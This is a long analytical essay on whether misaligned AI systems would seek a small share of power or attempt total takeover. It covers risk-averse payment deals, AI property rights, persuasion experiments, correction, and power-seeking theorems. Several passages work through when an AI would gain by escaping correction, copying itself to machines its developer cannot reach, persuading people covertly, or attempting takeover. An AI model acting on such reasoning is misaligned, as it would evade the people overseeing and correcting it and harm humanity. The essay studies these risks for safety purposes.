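In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, published in June 2026, Elliott Thornley and MacAskill propose training AI systems to value each additional unit of resources, such as money and computing power, less than the last. If a risk-neutral AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and will get nothing if it fails, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to make cooperation the better choice. Humans would then lose most of what they wanted to protect, and *Risk-Averse AIs* adds that the AI might not believe such a large promise. If it thought there was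 only a 50% chance that people would keep their word, even an offer of the entire universe would be no better than rebellion.

A risk-averse AI would accept much less. The Forethought abstract describes training an AI to prefer a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. According to *Risk-Averse AIs*, the necessary payments could be as low as about ten cents a day. People could easily afford that and build a long record of paying it, and the money would do little to help an AI take over later.

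How little the AI would accept depends on exactly how its value grows with its resources. Compare an AI whose value is the square root of its resources with one that values x dollars at 1 − e^(−x/100), which can never exceed 1. Both prefer the certain $40. Offered an even chance of owning the universe, the first would demand a quarter of the universe to stay loyal, while the second would settle for just over $69. Passing the $40 test therefore doesn't show that an AI would accept little. Its value also has to level off quickly, and has to do so for stakes far larger than any a company could offer in a test.

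The AI also has to be able to keep its reward or turn it into something lasting, which Thornley calls "banking". In his example, the chance of catastrophe is 99% if the AI gives honest advice and 50% if it rebels. Honest advice can still be the better choice if the AI has at least a 49.5% chance of banking its gains before the catastrophe. He thinks almost every goal allows banking. An AI that wants to maximise the number of paperclips ever created can make some now, and one that wants paperclips to exist in the year 3000 could launch them into space.

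Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AI at Redwood Research, says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that AI systems don't need inner experiences to take part in deals, and only need to act as if they can make them.

Readers of the proposal objected that an AI that works for payment may do only as well as its employer can measure, which is a serious weakness in safety research, where mistakes are hard to see. Adversaries might also find risk-averse systems easy to manipulate, and an AI that its developer can satisfy with a few dollars may well be open to other offers. Readers also worried that payments would only delay a rebellion until it was more likely to succeed. This depends on how the AI's value grows with its resources. If the chance of success rose to 99%, the AI with square-root value would demand 98% of the universe, but the other would still accept about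 $461.

One participant in a discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* suggested that people might be better off with risk-seeking systems. Such systems might attempt takeovers that were very unlikely to succeed, and a failed attempt would be much clearer evidence of danger than an accepted payment. *Risk-Averse AIs* replies that the help people could buy from risk-averse systems would reduce future danger more than that evidence would, without the risk that one of those attempts succeeds.

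Another kind of guarantee is an agreement to share the future, made before anyone knows who will win it. Suppose a hundred equal holders face a fair contest for everything. If each values a share of the future at its square root, an equal division is worth ten times as much to each of them as the contest. Holders with linear value are indifferent, and those whose value rises faster than their share prefer the contest. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026) compares such agreements to insurance against lightning, which nobody will sell after the house has been struck. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a scenario without early deals in which one power pulls ahead, has no further reason to negotiate, and leaves the losers with nothing.

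Early agreements have their own dangers. Courts might not enforce contracts over future influence, so the parties might need AI systems to arbitrate and enforce them. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* also warns that people could commit to hugely consequential terms before they are wise enough to judge them, and that once AI has made their labour worthless, they might be unable to earn back what they signed away.

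## What an AI could gain short of takeover

An AI too weak to take over can still earn money or persuade people to share its goals. Both depend on people leaving it running with its goals intact, which they may refuse to do once they see what those goals are.

### Earning a share

Barnett counts ordinary earning as taking over a small fraction of the world. He sees no sign that force becomes better than trade above some level of skill, so very capable AI systems that seek power might just become very rich.

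Force also has drawbacks that trade lacks. A plot can fail, and the AI behind it may then be shut down. Each accomplice also raises the chance that the plot is discovered early. If each of twenty accomplices has an independent 5% chance of giving the plot away, it has only about a 36% chance of staying secret. An AI that buys what it wants can have any number of partners without this risk.

Trade could leave people with no power. Barnett accepts that the human share of income could fall towards zero if people have nothing valuable left to offer. Every sale might be voluntary, even though the sellers would never have agreed to the final result. Some would call this a takeover even though nobody broke a law. They would call it a bad one if the AI systems then used the future for goals that people find worthless. An AI with odd values gets as much from earned wealth as from seized wealth, provided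 it can keep what it earns.

### When conquest would pay better

Trade beats conquest today largely because war destroys what makes a country rich. *agi and war* gives the example of the United States, which might easily occupy Mexico but would not find the land and goods alone worth the trouble. Extracting value from an occupied population would be very hard, and the United States would lose an important trading partner. The post argues that artificial general intelligence would make conquest more profitable than trade, because human wages would fall to the cost of running an AI and people would live on income from their property, which is much easier to steal than their labor.

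Cheap rebuilding and copied workers, which a commenter on Grace's post expected to make conquest pay again, would push in the same direction. A simple formula shows how these changes combine. Let h be the fraction of a country's worth that lies in its people and infrastructure, d the fraction of that part that a war would destroy for good, and c what the war takes from the attacker, as a fraction of the same total. A successful conqueror then gains

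1 − hd − c

The table uses invented numbers, with c at 0.1.

| Situation | h | d | Conqueror's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled people and fragile infrastructure | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9% |
| The same, but the victor can rebuild and copy workers | 0.9 | 0.2 | 72% |
| Human work is worth little | 0.1 | 0.9 | 81% |

If peaceful trade would bring the stronger side 15% of the country's worth, it should trade in the first case and attack in the other two. In the second case, attacking is better than trading as long as the chance of winning is above about 30%. But the commenter also allowed that war could go on destroying most of what it was meant to win, because matter that someone has turned into computers is itself infrastructure.

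Cheap rebuilding mainly benefits actors that are already strong. An AI with 1% of the world would lose most wars, and others could seize its data centres. If conquest becomes profitable again, such an AI has more reason to worry about being attacked by its neighbours than to attack them.

The passage on Rome that the commenter quoted credits investment with raising output per person by about a quarter. That figure comes from a rough estimate by Richard Saller, and the true one could be 15% or 30%. The passage puts the gain from conquest at 1,200%, but growth from 5 million to 60 million people is an increase of 1,100%. Over three hundred years, conquest added about 0.8% a year and investment about 0.07%.

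The contrast is large, but the first figure is output per person and the second is the number of people under Roman rule. Most of those people would have been farming anyway, so conquest largely transferred their output from other rulers to Rome.

The passage also says that war had these high returns "if you won". If twelve equal states of 5 million people fight until one rules all 60 million, the winner grows twelvefold. But each state had only a one in twelve chance of winning, so the average gain is zero before counting what the wars destroyed. A ruler who expected to win had a strong reason to fight, and the others might have had to fight because their neighbours would attack them anyway. Rome's success is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI with a small share should expect to gain from war.

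### Property and contracts

An AI cannot own property under present law, so whatever it earns belongs to the people who run it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts would make people safer, even if nobody solves alignment.

Their argument begins with a game between humanity and one AI with different goals. The AI is about as capable as people overall, so either side could win a war. Each side chooses, without knowing the other's choice, whether to attack or leave the other alone. For humans, attacking means shutting the AI down or retraining it. The payoffs are illustrative.

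| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave the AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does. It brings 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side stays peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

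Trade can remove the incentive to attack a peaceful opponent by making peace worth more. If peaceful trade brought each side an extra 2,500, for example, leaving a peaceful opponent alone would be worth 5,500, while attacking it would still be worth only 5,000. But without property rights an AI could not keep what it earned, and without enforceable contracts neither side could rely on the other to deliver.

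How much trade is needed to keep the peace depends on how much the two sides rely on each other. In one extension of the model, an AI manages supply chains and electricity grids while people still run the power plants and data centres. Each side gets 3,500 from peace, but the AI can get 4,000 by attacking while the humans remain peaceful. The AI therefore still attacks, and humans who expect this will attack too.

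If the AI also needs human workers to maintain and expand its data centres, peace is worth 4,000 to each side. A surprise attack is worth 3,000 to the AI if it is the attacker, and 2,000 to humans if they are. If both attack, each side gets 500. Neither side now wants to attack a peaceful opponent, but each still wants to attack a hostile one, so mutual fear can still start a war. The AI prefers peace if it thinks the chance of a human attack is below two thirds, and humans prefer peace if they think the chance of an AI attack is below 80%.

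Critics of the original model point out that it treats humanity as a single player, when the first such AI would deal with a particular company or government with its own interests. The game also has only one round, while real dealings would go on for years and let both sides build trust or punish a betrayal. An AI might even rewrite its own code so that it could not attack, and prove this to people, though the same ability would let it make a threat believable.

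The model also covers only an AI that humans could still defeat. Property rights would help such an AI grow, and growth creates the commitment problem that Fearon described, in which the majority attacks while it can still win. If the AI instead grows until humans can no longer hurt it, whether it respects their property depends on what it still gains from them. Rights can therefore protect a small share for some time, but they do not guarantee the same share of the long-run future.

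### Changing what people want

An AI's success with the kind of open promotion Grace recommends would depend partly on whether it is more persuasive than its human competitors. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy positions. They then exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a human or an AI that argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

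Most groups of human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the ten positions themselves and had about eight paid hours to research them. The table shows how far each group shifted agreement on average, compared with the control group, and how many points further the AI systems shifted it.

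| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI systems also converted more opponents. Of the people who began by opposing a position, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

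Most of the advantage seems to come from speed. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, they did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Groups that made more of these claims persuaded people more, whether or not the claims were true.

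In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

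An AI that talks to the same person repeatedly might achieve more. As a rough illustration, suppose each conversation shifts someone by 12.9 points, the effects add up, and they fade at the rate the follow-up suggests. With one conversation every ten months, the shift that remains just before the next one settles at about 2 points. With one a month, it settles at about 60. Real effects can't keep adding up like this, because the scale has only 100 points, but the difference shows why the frequency of conversations matters. The experiments did not measure whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

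A lasting change of 1.9 points in someone's view of a policy would still be far from a change in values. People can change their minds about a tax because they have learned something about its effects, without changing what they want. Grace's argument requires only superficial changes, but they must last or the AI must keep renewing them. The participants had also agreed to a paid conversation with a stranger, and may have listened more patiently than people who never asked to discuss politics.

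The AI systems in these experiments argued for positions that people had chosen. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasive AI could give more power to whoever can afford the best systems, or to the companies that build them and decide what they will argue for. Cheap access could instead help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. In all these cases, people gain the influence. An AI could promote its own values only if its developer permitted it or didn't notice.

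### When people notice

In reply to Grace, a commenter objected that developers would train AI systems not to show unwanted motives. Human institutions tend to retrain or replace systems until they behave the way people want. Misaligned systems would then end up with either almost no power or so much that nobody could modify them.

Grace's comparison with a person who writes a blog post about an odd preference fails here. Readers may ignore the post, but nobody can rewrite its author's mind. An AI that publishes the same post warns its developer about its goal and gives the developer a reason to change it. Property rights would not solve this problem, because a developer who can still retrain an AI that owns a fortune can remove the goal the money was meant to serve.

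An AI's prospects are worst when it has enough influence for people to notice but not enough to resist correction. An AI that does its job and never visibly pursues anything else gets little of what it wants, but gets it reliably. As its influence becomes noticeable, people are more likely to step in, and it may lose both what it has gained and the position that let it gain anything. Once it can resist correction, its prospects improve steeply.

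Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI can secure 0.01% of the future without anyone noticing and has a 90% chance of keeping it. Its expected share is 0.009%. If it tries for 0.1% and has a 5% chance of escaping correction, its expected share falls to 0.005%. But if it tries for 1% with the same 5% chance, its expected share is 0.05%, more than five times what it could expect from staying unnoticed. The attempt at 1% is worse than staying unnoticed only if the chance of escaping correction is below 0.9%. Correction can therefore reduce the expected return on a mid-sized attempt to far less than a proportional share without making the attempt worse than staying unnoticed.

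The steep part of this curve could lie far below control of even half the world. An AI that copies itself to computers its developer cannot reach may have a tiny share of the world's resources and still be safe from retraining. It would still be at risk from everyone else, and it would have to compete with other AI systems that people trust and support.

Some kinds of influence could survive an AI's retraining, because the people it had already persuaded would not immediately return to their old views. But judging by the follow-up, about six sevenths of the effect on their policy views would disappear within months, unless the AI's ideas had begun to spread from person to person by then.

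Another commenter suggested that an AI trained not to persuade people openly might learn to do it in ways its developer doesn't notice, and so keep a moderate amount of power. The commenter added that the AI would do this only if it still expected to gain less from attempting a takeover. Individual listeners may be poor at spotting such hidden persuasion. In the persuasion experiments, participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of its claims were false. A developer would have a better chance of finding a pattern by comparing millions of conversations.

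An AI could also combine open and hidden strategies. One commenter thought an AI's best plan would be to promote its values through writing and videos, as far as it could without provoking correction, while preparing to take over later. An audience would help, since followers can provide money and other support. If so, AI systems that openly promote harmless oddities could still be planning a takeover, which would weaken Grace's hope that people might expect less scheming.

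People could also give an AI more reason to stay at the safe lower end. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AI systems some of the unintended things they want when these take few resources. For example, if an AI wants training to reinforce its behaviour, a company could do this to a copy that does no critical work. Some existing models may prefer not to be retired, or to keep a public voice through a blog, and a company could grant either wish without giving up much. The AI would then have something to lose by misbehaving. These are small favours in the present, unlike the guaranteed shares of the future discussed earlier.

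The proposal comes with warnings that satisfied systems might try less hard at their work, and that in some circumstances they might become mainly motivated by more ambitious goals. The proposal would also stop being reliable protection once AI systems with wants that take few resources to satisfy became vastly more powerful than people.

Correction works only if somebody can and will carry it out. Commenters on Grace's post discussed a system that leaks or that its developer releases openly, so that many groups run their own copies with few restrictions. The developer could not retrain those copies, and their owners might value them because they do things other systems refuse to do. Such a system could keep moderate influence as long as it stayed useful to somebody. One participant doubted that this would last long enough to change the world's values, because an AI that could support itself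 through crime could probably also speed up AI research dramatically. A leading company would then have built something much more powerful before the escaped system achieved much.

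## Does the argument for AI takeover assume a jump?

According to a well-known argument, AI systems with almost any goal would take over if they could. Even an AI that could earn or persuade its way to a small share of the future might prefer to take over. Grace thinks people often assume there is a jump between partial and total control. If the argument depends on that assumption and the assumption is wrong, people have less reason to expect takeover attempts.

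Grace's evidence is what she sees among the people she knows. She writes that they are very interested in AI taking over the world, and that their big question is what could lift an entity out of the "melange of inter-agent conflict" and into "solipsistic hegemony". Published work is more mixed.

### How writers describe the danger

The best-known term for the danger, *decisive strategic advantage*, is all-or-nothing. In 2014 Bostrom defined it as technological and other advantages great enough for an AI to achieve "complete world domination". The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry on the term uses the same standard. It adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than the ability to threaten destruction, because a dominant actor may need to be safe from every existing or future attack.

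However, this definition only describes what an AI can do. Someone can use it and still believe that controlling 99% of the world would be worth 99% as much to the AI as controlling all of it. An AI could also cause a catastrophe without such an advantage, for instance by launching an attack that destroyed both civilisation and itself.

Carlsmith's argument, as Thorstad sets it out, also ends in total loss. It holds that by 2070 it will be possible to build powerful AI agents, there will be strong incentives to build them, and aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. Some misaligned systems will then seek power over people, and this problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power, which will be an existential catastrophe. In this argument, the problem grows by degrees. Carlsmith has also written that an AI might begin by wanting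 only somewhat more freedom or resources, though he remarks that human rebellions are often all-or-nothing. That could be true even if the value of power is proportional to the amount held. A rebel who seizes one province may face the same punishment as one who marches on the capital, so a small rebellion can be as risky as a large one but gain less.

In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes three things AI systems could do to people: hold illegitimate power over them, take away their ability to build good lives, or replace them in deciding how civilisation develops. He defines the third by degree, so humanity suffers it to the extent that it lacks influence. He also mentions that people could lose influence without any takeover if AI makes the world too complex for them to understand or shape. Research since 2025 on gradual disempowerment develops a similar idea,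 that people could lose influence little by little as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government. Christiano measured influence in percentages from the start in his argument about strategy-stealing.

Grace seems to be right about the vocabulary and less clearly right about the reasoning, though this is based on a few texts rather than a survey. Writers who worry about catastrophe also have a good reason, independent of what an AI values, to concentrate on total control, because people could live with losing 1% of the future to an AI but not with losing all of it.

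### The pull of certainty

If people do overrate the last percentage point, the *certainty effect* might explain it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described this bias in 1979. In one of their experiments, 80% of participants preferred a guaranteed 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. Kahneman and Tversky then divided both chances by four, which kept the ratio between them the same but removed the guarantee. Given a choice between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% of participants preferred the larger prize.

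In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula to choices of this kind. In their formula, raising the chance of a prize from 99% to 100% adds almost nine percentage points to the weight people give the prize, while an extra percentage point near 50% adds only about half a point. So someone who thinks of control over the world as a chance of getting what they want might feel that complete control is much better than nearly complete control.

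No study seems to have tested this explanation. Researchers could ask people how much an AI would gain by going from 49% to 50% of the world, and how much by going from 99% to 100%. They would have to specify that the last rival was harmless. Otherwise, people might rate the last percentage point highly for the sensible reason that a surviving rival is dangerous.

The certainty effect also makes a guaranteed small share more attractive than a gamble for everything, so an AI with this bias would be less inclined to attempt a takeover. The bias could distort how people picture total control, but it gives no reason to expect an AI to gamble for it.

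### From wanting more to wanting everything

The argument for AI takeover starts from the claim that more resources would help with most goals. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Everything could be a red cube, but both projects need energy and there may not be enough for both. If twice the energy lets the first person paint twice as many things red, more energy always helps, but there is no point at which a little more brings a sudden jump in how much gets painted.

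The conclusion that an AI will seek more resources needs an assumption about what the AI would give up to get them, because an agent only has reason to pursue something if it is worth more than what the agent gives up. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, says that a billion dollars would help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad would also find more money useful, and hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Neither example involves a jump in the value of money.

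The last step, from seeking more to seeking everything, depends on how much an AI must give up for each further gain. Suppose each percentage point of the world is worth one unit to an AI. If gaining each point means giving up half a unit, the AI will continue until it has everything. If each point requires giving up more than the one before, and the eleventh requires more than one unit, it will stop at 10%. Its values are the same in both cases. Bales notes that AI systems might want enormous wealth and not be easily satisfied, because more money usually lets a system achieve its goals more fully. That makes very large ambitions more plausible, but an AI that wants enormous wealth might still decide that a war for the rest of the world isn't worth fighting.

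Grace made this point about her own goals, such as finding romance. She thinks taking over the universe would help if it were effortless, but it is so hard that the idea is laughable for almost any human goal. Takeover would probably be easier for an AI, and she asks whether it would be so much easier that it goes from laughable to always the best move. She thinks the usual argument leaves this quantitative question open.

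Grace also applied the argument to corporations. They pursue profit, which differs from what people want overall, and they would benefit from more power, yet few people expect one to seize the world. A defender could answer that corporations consist of people who restrain them, or that they are not intelligent or coherent enough. Grace responds that these conditions then belong in the argument about AI, and that a defender has to show that an AI would not be restrained in the same way. The comparison is useful because a corporation can pursue unlimited profit and still stay within most laws.

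### Comparing takeover with the best alternative

Carlsmith proposes a framework for deciding when a rational AI would try to take over. The AI must be able to make plans, act on them and stick to them, and it must consider takeover as an option. It must also care about outcomes far enough in the future for takeover to help achieve them. An AI that has five minutes to fetch a coffee gains nothing from conquering the world if that would take a year. In a similar example from Grace, a player who mainly wants to win a timed chess game has no reason to spend the game saving money for better lessons.

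If these conditions hold, the AI's decision depends on five quantities. They are the worth of the world it would control, how much it dislikes what it must do to get there, its chance of success, the worth of a failed attempt, and the worth of its best plan that doesn't involve takeover. If A is the worth of the world it would win, I its dislike of the means, p its chance of success, F the worth of failure and B the worth of the best alternative, then attempting takeover is better when

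p(A − I) + (1 − p)F > B

which means that the AI needs a chance of success above (B − F) / (A − I − F). The table illustrates this with a scale on which control of an undamaged world is worth 100. In the first five rows, the AI's best alternative is a sure 1% of the future and worth is proportional to its share.

| The AI's situation | A | I | F | B | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
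| It wins an undamaged world and has no scruples | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1% |
| The war ruins half of the world | 50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2% |
| It must share the prize equally with nine other AI systems | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| It strongly dislikes lying and killing | 100 | 90 | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| It fears failure | 100 | 0 | −50 | 1 | 34% |
| It already has nearly everything it wants | 100 | 0 | 0 | 99.9 | 99.9% |

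Several obstacles together can deter an AI much more than one. If the war ruins half of the world, ten systems share the rest, and the AI values failure at −5, it needs a 60% chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile.

A jump in value would make takeover more attractive by making the alternative worth less. If 1% of the future were worthless to the AI, B would fall from 1 to 0. In the first row, the AI would then attempt takeover at any chance of success instead of needing 1%. In the row where it fears failure, the chance it needs would only fall from 34% to 33%. A jump therefore makes little difference to many weak AI systems, because their alternative was already worth little. It makes far more difference to a strong AI that could peacefully get half of the future. That AI would need a 50% chance of winning if value were proportional to share, but would accept any chance if half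 were worth nothing to it.

Bostrom's example of an AI that wants to make at least one paperclip belongs in the last row. The AI takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists and make spares. If it is already 99.9% sure that it has succeeded, takeover can raise its confidence by at most 0.1 percentage points. Carlsmith points out that even a 1% chance that people would respond by shutting the AI down and destroying the paperclip makes the plan less appealing.

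The framework compares takeover with the best alternative, but an AI could also choose a plan in between, such as stealing money, copying itself to another company's computers or gaining control of one small country. Carlsmith says the same comparison applies to these milder forms of power-seeking. Leaving them out makes the choice look more all-or-nothing than it is. Suppose an AI can choose between a plan with a 2% chance of taking the whole future and a plan with a 30% chance of illegally securing a tenth of it, and gets nothing if its plan fails. If it values a tenth of the future a tenth as much as the whole, the first plan is worth 2% of the whole on average and the second is worth 3%. An AI might therefore do serious harm without attempting a takeover.

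### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will tend to seek power. The best-known result is by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), and Thorstad explains it in detail. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each one. Later rewards count for less, depending on a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. The agent's plan determines how often it visits each state.

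One state offers more options than another if the patterns of visits available from it include a copy of every pattern available from the other, after swapping the labels of some states. The power of a state s is

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total reward the agent can get from s with the best plan, and R(s) is the reward it receives in s, which is left out because power concerns the future. E is the average over the goals the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite when the agent is very patient.

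Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options usually have at least as much power as states with fewer. Under a further condition about which states the agent can reach, moving towards more options is also optimal at least as often as moving towards fewer. "Usually" here means that if we start with any set of beliefs about the rewards and shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many shufflings favour the state with more options as favour the other.

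For example, suppose a very patient agent can either shut down forever or enter a room and settle in one of two places. Three different rewards can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so the agent avoids shutdown in two thirds of the cases. If the room had ninety-nine places, the agent would avoid shutdown in 99% of the cases.

The same example shows what extra options are worth if each reward is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With one place to settle, the agent can expect a reward of 0.5. With two it can expect 0.67, with nine 0.9, and with ninety-nine 0.99. The hundredth place adds only about 0.0001. Power in this sense rises quickly at first and then levels off, rather than jumping at total control.

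The theorems also don't cover what an agent would sacrifice to gain more options. Turner and colleagues conjectured that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but did not prove it. Thorstad objects that even if agents resist shutdown, it doesn't follow that they will disempower humanity to prevent it. An agent that wants to save the whales also seeks power in this technical sense, because it does better with more options.

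### When the total is fixed

Turner's original model has only one agent. Stavrianos, working with Turner, extended it to games in which several players choose their actions independently and their rewards always add up to the same total. A player's power is the highest reward it could expect given what the others are doing, averaged over the goals it might have. The players' powers add up to at least the fixed total, and to exactly that total only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing its own strategy.

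A coin game shows how the sum can be higher. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a prize of 1 if the coins match, and the second wins it if they differ. If both always show heads, the first player wins. But the second could win by switching to tails, so each has a power of 1 and their powers add up to 2. If both choose at random with equal chances, neither can expect more than half the prize by playing differently, so each has a power of 1/2 and their powers add up to 1.

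Stavrianos concludes that power becomes scarcer as players get better, because each loses the chance to exploit the others' mistakes. One reader found this obvious, but Turner replied that it had surprised him because he had expected the players' power always to add up to the same total.

This supports treating power as something competitors divide, but only if their goals are completely opposed. Grace objects that arguments about AI seem to assume control is zero-sum when it isn't. Her objection is compatible with this result, because people and an AI could have partly compatible goals. Even when goals are completely opposed, the result contains no jump. An AI takes one percentage point of power from everyone else whether its share rises from 1% to 2% or from 99% to 100%.

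### An AI with random desires

Bostrom's argument also relies on the idea that an intelligent agent could have almost any goal. Gallow takes this idea literally. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices she is likely to make. He represents her desires as a number for each way the world could turn out, and no outcome is more likely than another to satisfy her.

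Between any two actions, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if one of them is gathering resources. When she has at least three options, however, Gallow finds some biases, including one toward actions that leave less to chance. If the strength of her desire for each outcome follows a bell curve, the satisfaction she expects from an uncertain action tends to be middling, because it averages over many outcomes. A predictable action is more often very good or very bad by her standards, so it is more often the best available. In one of Gallow's examples with three actions, the most predictable is best about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29%.

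This bias towards certainty doesn't involve a jump either. Gallow measures an action's predictability by squaring the probability of each outcome, adding the squares and taking the square root. An action with a certain outcome scores 1. An action with a 99% chance of one outcome and a 1% chance of another scores 0.99, and an action with two equally likely outcomes scores 0.71.

Sia is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose she can either keep them and later choose between two prizes, or change them and certainly get the first prize. If she may also care whether her desires change, there are three outcomes to compare, and keeping her desires leaves two of them open. She therefore keeps them two thirds of the time.

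For a similar reason, Sia favours choices that lead to further choices. If she sees one prize a day for twenty-six days and can accept only one, she takes the first about 4% of the time. But this doesn't mean she will protect her life. Gallow imagines that Sia can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Her bias favours roulette, because surviving leads to more choices.

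Whether any of this makes Sia dangerous depends on her circumstances. A world without people might be more predictable, but trying to eliminate them could be very unpredictable, because they would fight back. People also give her more decisions to make. Gallow concludes that the thesis contains some truth but doesn't make existential catastrophe the default outcome.

Gallow's result depends heavily on what counts as a possible desire. Sia may care about any detail of how the world turns out, including which action she takes, so resources have no special status. But resources are useful to an AI with one of the goals that people usually worry about, such as making as many of some object as possible. People who train an AI to earn money or run a company don't choose its desires at random, and large amounts of resources help with some of those goals. Gallow therefore shows that the danger doesn't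 follow from rationality alone, but he leaves open how dangerous the goals of actual AI systems would be.

### How far wrong a goal has to be

In his 2026 paper, Thorstad argues that leading defences of instrumental convergence fail to show that AI agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree. The paper develops a distinction he drew in a 2023 blog post, so it isn't independent support for that critique.

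One of his objections to Turner and colleagues is that people could remove the threat by adding harmless options. His example replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. Because Dreamland offers more options than the outside world, the theorem implies that most agents would enter it. In the earlier example of a room with two places, a third of agents choose shutdown, but 98% would choose Dreamland if it had ninety-eight states. If a defender replies that an intelligent agent would see all these states as basically the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do.

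Thorstad also questions what follows from shuffling rewards. He would help an old lady across the street rather than rob her. Swapping the values he puts on these two outcomes would make him a robber, but this doesn't show that he could easily have become one. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but that doesn't make harm likely. His upbringing explains his values, and the shuffling doesn't account for it. Training could likewise make some goals far more likely than others in an AI. The objection is convincing against a prediction based only on counting, but it gives no reason to think the training will succeed.

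Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong. An agent that learned to open chests with keys began to collect keys and ignore chests. Another, rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head. But an AI that valued green tea slightly too much would also be misaligned, and it would not be dangerous. For misalignment to lead to catastrophe, he says, an AI would have to care far too little about whether it disempowered people, or value some other goal so highly that it outweighed this concern.

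He doubts that more capable systems will make such large mistakes. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but much weaker evidence about what an AI would do while pursuing a goal over months with real power, since an agent can understand a rule without following it.

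Another goal could outweigh an AI's concern for people without any jump in value. Suppose an AI dislikes disempowering humanity as much as it would dislike losing a thousand galaxies, and otherwise values every galaxy equally. Winning all 20 billion galaxies in Forethought's estimate would then outweigh that scruple by a factor of 20 million, and winning only 1% of them would still outweigh it by a factor of 200,000. If value is proportional to the number of galaxies won, large enough stakes can therefore outweigh any scruple of fixed size. A scruple that the AI refused to trade for any number of galaxies would protect people better.

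### If takeover is easy

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument depends above all on the assumption that some AI systems will be able to take over very easily, with a high chance of success and in many ways. If that is true, such an AI has little reason to fear failure, and it can look for a method that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. For example, an AI taught not to lie may have a way to take over without saying anything it counts as a lie.

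Under this assumption, the argument works even if the AI values the future in proportion to the share it controls. Such an AI, with a 99% chance of success, no scruples about takeover and nothing if it fails, will make the attempt unless its best alternative is worth at least 99% of the future. If that alternative is a sure 1%, the AI needs no special desire for total control to prefer takeover. Even an AI that values its share by the square root of its size would make the attempt.

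An AI might not want to take over even if it could do so easily. Carlsmith compares takeover to winning a kingdom, which is much more attractive if the kingdom is peaceful and flourishing than if the only way to win it is to destroy it with nuclear weapons. An AI may also have other wishes that takeover would interrupt. Someone who wants to make one paperclip and spend the next week with their family has little reason to leave for a month of conquest. A defender of the takeover argument can reply that a sufficiently powerful AI could take over the world intact and satisfy its other wishes too, but each of these replies assumes that the AI is even more powerful.

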